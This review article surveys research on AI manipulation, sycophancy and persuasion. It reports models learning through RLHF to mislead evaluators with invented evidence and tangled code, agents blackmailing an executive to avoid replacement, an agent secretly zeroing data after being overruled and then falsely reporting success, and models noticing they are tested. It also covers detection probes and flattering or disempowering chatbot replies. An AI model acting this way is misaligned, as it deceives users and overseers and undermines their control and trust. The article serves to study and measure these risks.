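Language models played all the users in these experiments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how a model's training affected real people. They looked for what they call unintended sophistry, in which a model gets better at convincing people that it is right without being right more often.

Researchers trained two small models with a standard form of RLHF, one to answer questions about long texts and one to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which was which. In the reading task, 35 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, were shown the model's choice and its argument and had three minutes to choose between two answers. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide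 whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

The team used two reward models for the reading task. They trained one on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study had found that people mostly rely on a few simple tests.

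| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

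The models' actual correctness barely improved. The reading task had only two possible answers, so an evaluator guessing at random would be wrong half the time. With the reward model built for that task, evaluators who read the trained model's arguments were wrong more than half the time.

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model might start out defending one answer and end up defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up statistics more convincing. This fits the idea that training strengthens habits a model already has.

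The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions. Tangled code contains no false claims, but it makes mistakes harder to find, so evaluators relied more on tests, and the model's faulty programs tended to pass them. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

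Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness does not explain their errors. For comparison, Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often, which is the best evidence that the flawed reward was responsible.

The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it in response to a hidden cue. Methods that detect deception researchers have built in may therefore fail to detect deception that emerges by accident.

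Three minutes is short for a passage of several thousand words, and people with an hour might have caught many of the errors. But much of the feedback that companies collect comes from people who spend even less time. Wen and colleagues mention untrained, anonymous users who take about a minute.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Companies and campaigns also have reasons to train models on what audiences choose. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, which the table below covers, the model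 also learned to predict the audience's comments.

The models had instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o checked their output against the original descriptions, biographies and articles, and human evaluators checked GPT-4o's accuracy.

| Share of messages that GPT-4o flagged | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
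| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

The most striking figure in the paper, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. At the scale of a social network, three extra false posts in every hundred would be a lot. But Llama's disinformation fell in the same setting even though its posts also became more popular, so training for popularity evidently does not always make a model less truthful.

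The falsehoods were often small. One sales pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric is harder to classify, because a candidate can attack opponents in inflammatory terms without deceiving anyone.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions from the original and the trained Llama model. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, so the gain in appeal carried over from simulated customers to real ones. Dishonesty probably doesn't explain most of that gain. After training, only about three more pitches in every thousand were flagged for misrepresentation, far too few to account for the preference. Something else, such as livelier writing, probably mattered more. Qwen's sales pitches fit the paper's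 idea of a bargain even less well, because they became less accurate while winning hardly any more customers.

### Models pursuing an assigned goal

A model might also pressure people in pursuit of a goal, even if no audience rates its messages. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested this with 16 models from several developers, without training them further. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that handles email at a fictional company. In the best-known version, Alex is instructed to serve American interests. It reads that the company is switching to a global strategy and that an executive, Kyle, will replace Alex that afternoon with a system that supports the new strategy. It also learns from Kyle's email that he is having an affair.

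Most of the models threatened Kyle without being told to. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models rarely did so, including GPT-4o at 15%, Claude Haiku 3.5 at 10% and Qwen3-235B at 9%. Llama 4 Maverick never did until the researchers made a small addition to the prompt, which raised its rate to 12%. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals could be enough to produce harmful behaviour, and no model misbehaved when both were absent.

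Blackmail is coercion rather than manipulation in the strict sense, because Kyle understands his situation. The experiment is still relevant because it tests whether a model will act against a person who is an obstacle to its assigned goal, without anyone suggesting it.

The researchers deliberately made blackmail look like the only way to succeed. Colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, the rest of the board was out of reach, and his likely successors agreed with him. A 96% rate under these conditions is weak evidence of how often an email assistant would blackmail anyone at work. Anthropic reported that models generally preferred ethical options when they had any, and in 2025 it knew of no such case in real use.

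A year later, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) traced the behaviour in its own models mainly to their initial training on text. At the time of Claude 4, most of the company's alignment training used ordinary chats without tools. When researchers applied a smaller version of that training to a smaller model, the model's rate of harmful behaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off. They concluded that alignment training had failed to remove the behaviour, and that faulty rewards had probably not taught it. The booking assistant, by contrast, learned to lie because lies earned good ratings.

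Training on similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced the rate from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the values behind the choice, it fell to 3%. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test.

However, the later models may partly have recognised the test. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the document Anthropic published with Haiku 4.5, which omits the full results for an expanded set of such scenarios. The model often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to be representative. The zeros are encouraging for these well-known scenarios but are weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

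In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models, and some of the failures they found count as manipulation. In one scenario, an AI agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment, and the project leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the agent, secretly replaced the crucial data with zeros and then reported that the run had completed successfully. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions. This is similar to the false hotel report, but no good rating was at stake here, and the model was acting on its own view of what the experiment should be.

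In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. Its output in 12 of the 20 runs also mentioned that it might be in a test. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in one run. Many of the others intervened without permission but told the team. In another scenario, models coached human coworkers to disclose confidential information. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models, because they had adjusted the scenarios to bring out failures in particular models.

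### How far the results carry

Williams and colleagues partly built in their result. They wrote simulated users who reward encouragement to take drugs, and the assistant learned to encourage drug use. This makes the experiment a poor guide to how often real users would reward such advice. But the researchers did not know beforehand that the model's safety training would fail within a few rounds, that the model would pick out one user in fifty, or that filtering would lead it to a subtler tactic.

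Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to give such ratings, which seems plausible. They did not train on real people because repeatedly releasing a harmful assistant would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also cite Wen and colleagues' study to argue that hired evaluators are harder to mislead than users about whom a model has some information. If so, the results with real evaluators probably understate the danger. That may be right about deception, but accepting a wrong answer about a text in three minutes is very different from relapsing on a chatbot's advice.

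The objection that the scenarios are contrived is strongest for blackmail, because the researchers had removed the alternatives. Anthropic answers that it was looking for early warnings and that unusual situations become more likely as more people use AI agents. Real incidents have since made this answer more convincing. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on the volunteer maintainer of a widely used software library to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), a model under test in summer 2026 tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code and used a false identity to vouch for itself.

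The training experiments all used small models. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights). El and Zou found a milder one in two newer small models. Larger models could be better at spotting vulnerable users, but their safety training might also be harder to undo. The tests of frontier models by Anthropic and by Lynch and colleagues can't settle this, because they involved no training on people's approval.

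Slow manipulation over many messages also has little experimental support so far. When Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with training on one or two steps. They blame their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but they have not shown this.

Evidence from commercial systems is mixed. OpenAI's overly flattering 2025 update to GPT-4o reached real users, whereas Meta's experiment with rewarding responses likely to earn heart reactions mainly led the model to say goodbye needlessly. Unlike Williams and colleagues' basic set-up, though, Meta's also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

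## Does this happen in the assistants people use?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using the chatbot each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

### An update that users liked

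The update combined several changes, including fresher data, new ways of using people's feedback and ChatGPT's memory of a user, and a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its second account of the episode, OpenAI explains that each change had looked beneficial by itself. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, the thumbs data probably made the shift larger. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

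OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes retraining the model without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The explanation is plausible, since Williams and colleagues produced much worse behaviour by training on simulated users' ratings, but we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its automated tests were generally good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but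 nobody had asked the testers to look for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the automated and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions, and released the update.

Users' approval therefore served both as a reward in training and as a reason to release the model. An A/B test that measures whether people like a model is poorly suited to detecting that it pleases them too much.

By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI had noticed a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testers' judgments, offer some models to volunteers first, and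 announce even small updates. OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work.

### How common is it?

The GPT-4o update was one bad release at one company. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for problems in ordinary use. The team, from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude models rated the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones, so that the researchers did not have to read users' chats.

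They rated three kinds of disempowerment potential. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Reality distortion occurs if the assistant leads this person to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, when in fact endangered species live there. Value judgement distortion occurs if the person has the facts right but adopts the assistant's view of whether economic needs matter more than nature. Action distortion occurs if the person's facts and values are intact but, being short of time, they ask the assistant to write a public comment and it argues for something they do not believe.

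Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, a news report, puts action distortion at one in 6,000. Value judgement distortion fell between the two. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

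The average also combines topics with very different rates. When the researchers counted moderate cases too, they found disempowerment potential in about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations.

In the severe cases of reality distortion, Claude tended to agree with what the user already suspected, and seldom invented a falsehood. Some users took technical glitches or a colleague's behaviour as proof that someone was watching them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In cases of action distortion, it wrote complete romantic messages for users, including emojis, with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them.

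The ratings depend partly on what the user does, so these figures are not rates of manipulation. A conversation is rated as having severe action distortion potential if the user hands over many decisions, even if Claude's advice is good and the user would endorse it on reflection. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a patient's reliance on a doctor, which makes harm possible even though a good doctor does not cause it. Agreeing with someone's delusion is much closer to manipulation than drafting a text message on request.

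The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have taken an action at odds with their values. Some sent a message that Claude had drafted and came back to write "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a likely lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. But rating errors could also make the rates too high, because even a few false alarms matter when the true count is around five conversations in ten thousand. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

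Like Claude, other assistants side with their users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The team chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

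That last number is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models had to choose between two verdicts, and choosing at random would also have cleared about half the authors. The comparison on general advice questions is better evidence of a lean towards the user, although it counts only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action (885 of 3,027 for the typical model). Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they counted the other replies in different ways.

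### Do users reward it?

In 2023 a team including Sharma reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that human feedback can favour agreement over accuracy. To see whether something similar holds for disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations rated moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

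The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that was not their own. The signs of the last two harms often include regret, whereas a person with a false belief usually doesn't know it is false, like the traveller who gives a thumbs-up to a false booking report.

Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less accommodating assistant. People who ask for personal advice might rate more generously, although the pattern held across topics.

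Users' high ratings of disempowering replies affect training only if the reward model learns the same preference. The researchers tested this with 360 invented prompts that invited such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best. The share of disempowering replies among those picked did not change much when the reward model had more to choose from. So at least one of Anthropic's reward models neither amplified nor corrected for the preference in users' ratings.

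Cheng and colleagues could draw stronger conclusions about cause and effect because they assigned people to assistants at random. In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Both versions of the chatbot ran on GPT-4o. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

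On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeable one. This may be partly because agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

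People nevertheless rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted their source more and were more inclined to use it again. Some described the agreeable chatbot as objective or honest. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but neither this nor a colder tone reduced the reply's effect on their judgement.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they have no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from people giving in to a chatbot that scolded them. They explain that a neutral version is hard to build because readers often took neutral replies as approval. In the live experiment, nobody had established who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The word "dependence" in the title is also too strong, since the researchers asked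 people about using the chatbot again but did not follow them to see whether they came to rely on it.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people over time in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About half discussed emotional and personal subjects, and the rest discussed government policy.

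The chatbots differed in how much they tried to form a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing an interest in the user's life. The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a pattern they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. Adding more made the chatbot warmer, and subtracting it made it colder and more formal.

At first people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm chatbots and grew to like the cold ones. They never found the warm ones more helpful. A company that collected ratings only after the first chat would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth nearly threefold.

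Attachment developed differently. Users of warm chatbots were sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet they felt less and less understood, and using a warm chatbot for a month had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health. People who had discussed emotional subjects ended up with worse emotional health than people who had discussed policy, but only by 0.06 standard deviations.

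Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from the chatbot while enjoying it less. They describe this as wanting without liking, a pattern psychologists know from addiction. But most of these people would probably have shown the pattern with a cold chatbot too. The researchers estimate that warmth produced one additional case for every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. For people who used a warm chatbot and also discussed emotional subjects, the estimate was one for every 11.

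The researchers set how warm the chatbots were in this experiment, so the results show how a friendly manner affects people but don't explain how assistants acquire one. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones showed more relationship-seeking behavior. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway to the level of warmth that produced the strongest attachment, and chatbots warmer than that level put people off.

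### Users who became delusional

A month-long trial with a cross-section of the public is unlikely to include many people in a mental health crisis, and a random week of chats is not much more likely to. *DelusionEval* (2026), a paper on testing chatbots for behaviour linked to delusions, argues that collections of everyday chats lack the long conversations and emotional dynamics that matter for vulnerable people.

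*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm in connection with a chatbot. Many of the logs were obtained through a support group. They contain 391,562 messages, and some users had exchanged tens of thousands within months. All 19 users had at some point treated the chatbot as sentient, and about half had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light. One user died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

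The researchers used a language model to label the messages, and it labeled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. In 37.5% of all the chatbots' messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance, for instance that an idea was the kind that becomes worth billions. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to do the same within its next three messages, and to claim or imply that it was conscious. Conversations continued more than twice as long after romantic messages from either side as after other messages.

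Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in just over half of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about a tenth. Users expressed violent thoughts about other people in another 82 messages. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts, 17% in one place and 33% in another.

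Most of the chats (81%) were with GPT-4o. But the flattering update was available for only a few days, and some of these users had been chatting for months, so the update alone can't explain what happened to them. The researchers also found sycophancy and delusional content in chats with the later GPT-5, but had too little data to compare the two models.

Moore and colleagues chose these users because they had come to harm, and had no logs from similar people who had not. The logs therefore can't show how often chatbots contribute to delusions, or whether these users would have become delusional anyway. Romantic messages may lengthen conversations, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send them. The sycophancy figure also includes messages that merely summarise what the user said, which a good therapist does too. The logs do show that chatbots repeatedly endorsed delusions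 over long periods, when a sensible friend would have raised doubts.

### Is it getting worse?

Among conversations that Claude's users rated, those with disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations for this comparison because Anthropic does not keep ordinary ones long enough. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. However, the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release, which weakens the case that the new models caused the increase.

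People were also discussing more personal subjects, which explains only part of the increase, because the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to reveal distress, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings.

The increase could be a side effect of better models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 50 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model eliminates 40 of those complaints, 5 of the remaining 60 conversations have disempowerment potential. The rate rises from 5% to 8.3%, although the number of conversations with disempowerment potential is the same. Sharma and colleagues think the rise probably had several causes.

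They also connect their findings to a broader concern, raised by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), that humanity could lose influence without any AI system seizing power. Today the economy and culture depend on people's work, which gives people some power to keep both in line with human values. If AI systems become better at that work, they could gradually displace people, who would then have less and less influence over how the economy and culture develop. Douglas and Duvenaud worked on both that paper and the Claude study.

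People compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. The people in these teams might let their assistants decide what to write and what to value, and the teams might still win because they are faster. If so, much economically and culturally important work would no longer reflect human values, even though a person had nominally approved all of it.

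The Claude study does not test whether gradual disempowerment is happening. It examined single conversations and found the least disempowerment potential in technical work, where assistants already do much of people's jobs. Gradual disempowerment can also happen without anyone being misled. A translator may understand exactly why clients have switched to software and keep her own values but still lose her influence, and fixing sycophancy would not help her.

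### Accident or design?

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew the GPT-4o update when it recognised the problem. Companies that make companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, can have a different incentive, because they may earn more if users stay longer. Moore and colleagues cite *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), in which De Freitas and colleagues found that such apps use emotional manipulation when users try to end a conversation.

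A chatbot might plead with a user to stay because the company instructed it to, because its training rewarded engagement, or because it is imitating human writing. An investigator would need to see the instructions and the training rewards to tell these causes apart, and chat logs don't include them.

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to curb sycophancy, because it makes people want to come back. OpenAI did withdraw a version of ChatGPT that users had liked in tests, but its flattery was conspicuous enough to cause a public backlash, and milder flattery might not have done so. Outside pressure has since grown. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI whose allegations included dependency, delusions and suicide. In December, 42 state attorneys general demanded that chatbot developers adopt safeguards against sycophantic and delusional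 outputs.

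## How strongly can AI systems change what people decide?

The lawsuits against OpenAI allege that a chatbot changed what people believed and did. Randomised experiments can test for that kind of influence more directly than chat logs can.

Experiments on AI influence measure different things. In studies of rational persuasion, a model argues for a position with reasons people can check. In studies of hidden steering, an adviser has an aim that the people it advises don't know about. Studies of deference measure how often people accept an adviser's choice instead of making their own. If ten people in a hundred change their minds, that may be good if the arguments were sound but bad if a hidden sponsor chose the conclusion.

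### Persuasion through sheer quantity

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, is the largest of these studies. Nineteen language models argued with 76,977 participants about 707 political issues. The study mainly measured rational persuasion, because the models used arguments to try to persuade people, although some of their factual claims were wrong. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the average effect at around 10 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the distance from mild opposition to indifference.

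Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Extra training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. *How do AI models persuade?*, the AI Security Institute's account of the study, reports that the extra training made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as much larger frontier models. A campaign would therefore not need a leading company's best model.

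The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, according to a check of 466,769 of their claims. The training rewarded persuasion, and accuracy fell, as it did when El and Zou used customers' choices to train models to write sales pitches. AISI cautions that this doesn't mean falsehoods persuade better than truths. A model that makes more claims may run out of reliable ones.

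A ten-point effect is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared frontier models with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were writing to a person or an AI.

The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the top tenth of 1,154 entrants to a persuasion tournament, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They also included 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in major international competitions and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows each group's effect on opinions relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

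| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they used about 50% more checkable claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

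The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in less than a second. Models held to roughly the debaters' length and pace were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims correlated strongly with the effect on opinions, and the correlation was about as strong for inaccurate claims as for accurate ones.

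This makes it less clear that the study measured rational persuasion, which requires that people can inspect the evidence. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims would mean one every 23 seconds. Hardly anyone could check them that fast, and people's suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Such a conversation may leave people better informed if the claims are true, but whether they are true depends on the model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

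### From opinions to signatures and money

People can report a changed opinion in a survey without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants first chatted for about seven minutes with a model that tried to persuade them to sign. To count as having signed, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

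The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Some models gave facts about the issue, while others appealed to emotion, asked people to plan exactly when and how they would act, evoked the regret they might feel later, or led them from small commitments to larger ones, so the study measured a mix of rational persuasion and techniques closer to sales pressure.

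All eight strategies increased signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies increased them the most, by 23.7 points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not generally those that produced the most signatures. The researchers compared only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the result suggests that opinion surveys alone may not show how strongly a model can influence decisions.

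Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Getting supporters to act is valuable to a campaign, and it is usually less troubling for the supporters than having their minds changed, because signing fitted the views they already held.

In the last experiment of the debater study, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had been raising money for the charity for seven years. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, so the experiment again mainly measured persuasion through information.

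The effects had faded when the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising chats.

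### Advisers with a hidden aim

In the persuasion studies, people could usually see which conclusion the other side wanted. A traveller who asks an assistant for advice doesn't expect it to favour a particular hotel. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an adviser secretly has a preference.

The 233 participants considered imaginary decisions about money, such as a purchase, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser and rated them again. One adviser aimed to help the participant, and another had instructions to promote a harmful option covertly. A third had the same instructions, plus a list of psychological tactics, including guilt, charm and false urgency.

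| Adviser | Switched to a harmful option, money | Switched to a harmful option, emotional | Found it helpful, money | Found it helpful, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed to help | 28.3% | 12.8% | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different figures for decisions about money, 62.3% for the adviser with a hidden aim and 35.8% for the helpful one. With these, the difference would be about 27 percentage points instead of about 33, which is still large.

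In the emotional scenarios, people were almost as likely to find the adviser with the hidden aim helpful as the one that tried to help them, so a company that trained an assistant on users' ratings would get little warning of manipulation from them. Giving the adviser a list of tactics didn't make it more effective overall, which fits the DeepMind team's finding that more frequent use of manipulative tactics doesn't reliably mean more influence. In the money scenarios, the list did make people more suspicious. Without being asked about motives, 28.9% of participants whose adviser had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only the hidden aim.

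The decisions were imaginary, so a bad choice had no real consequences for participants. The study also compared bad advice with good advice and had no group that decided alone, so some of the difference comes from the helpful adviser steering people away from harmful options.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

If people can spot bad arguments, a model should be worse at talking them into a falsehood than out of one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The conversations that promoted the theories count as hidden steering because participants learned only afterwards that the model had tried to mislead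 them.

The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version without its usual safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an instruction to make only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
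| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Told to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

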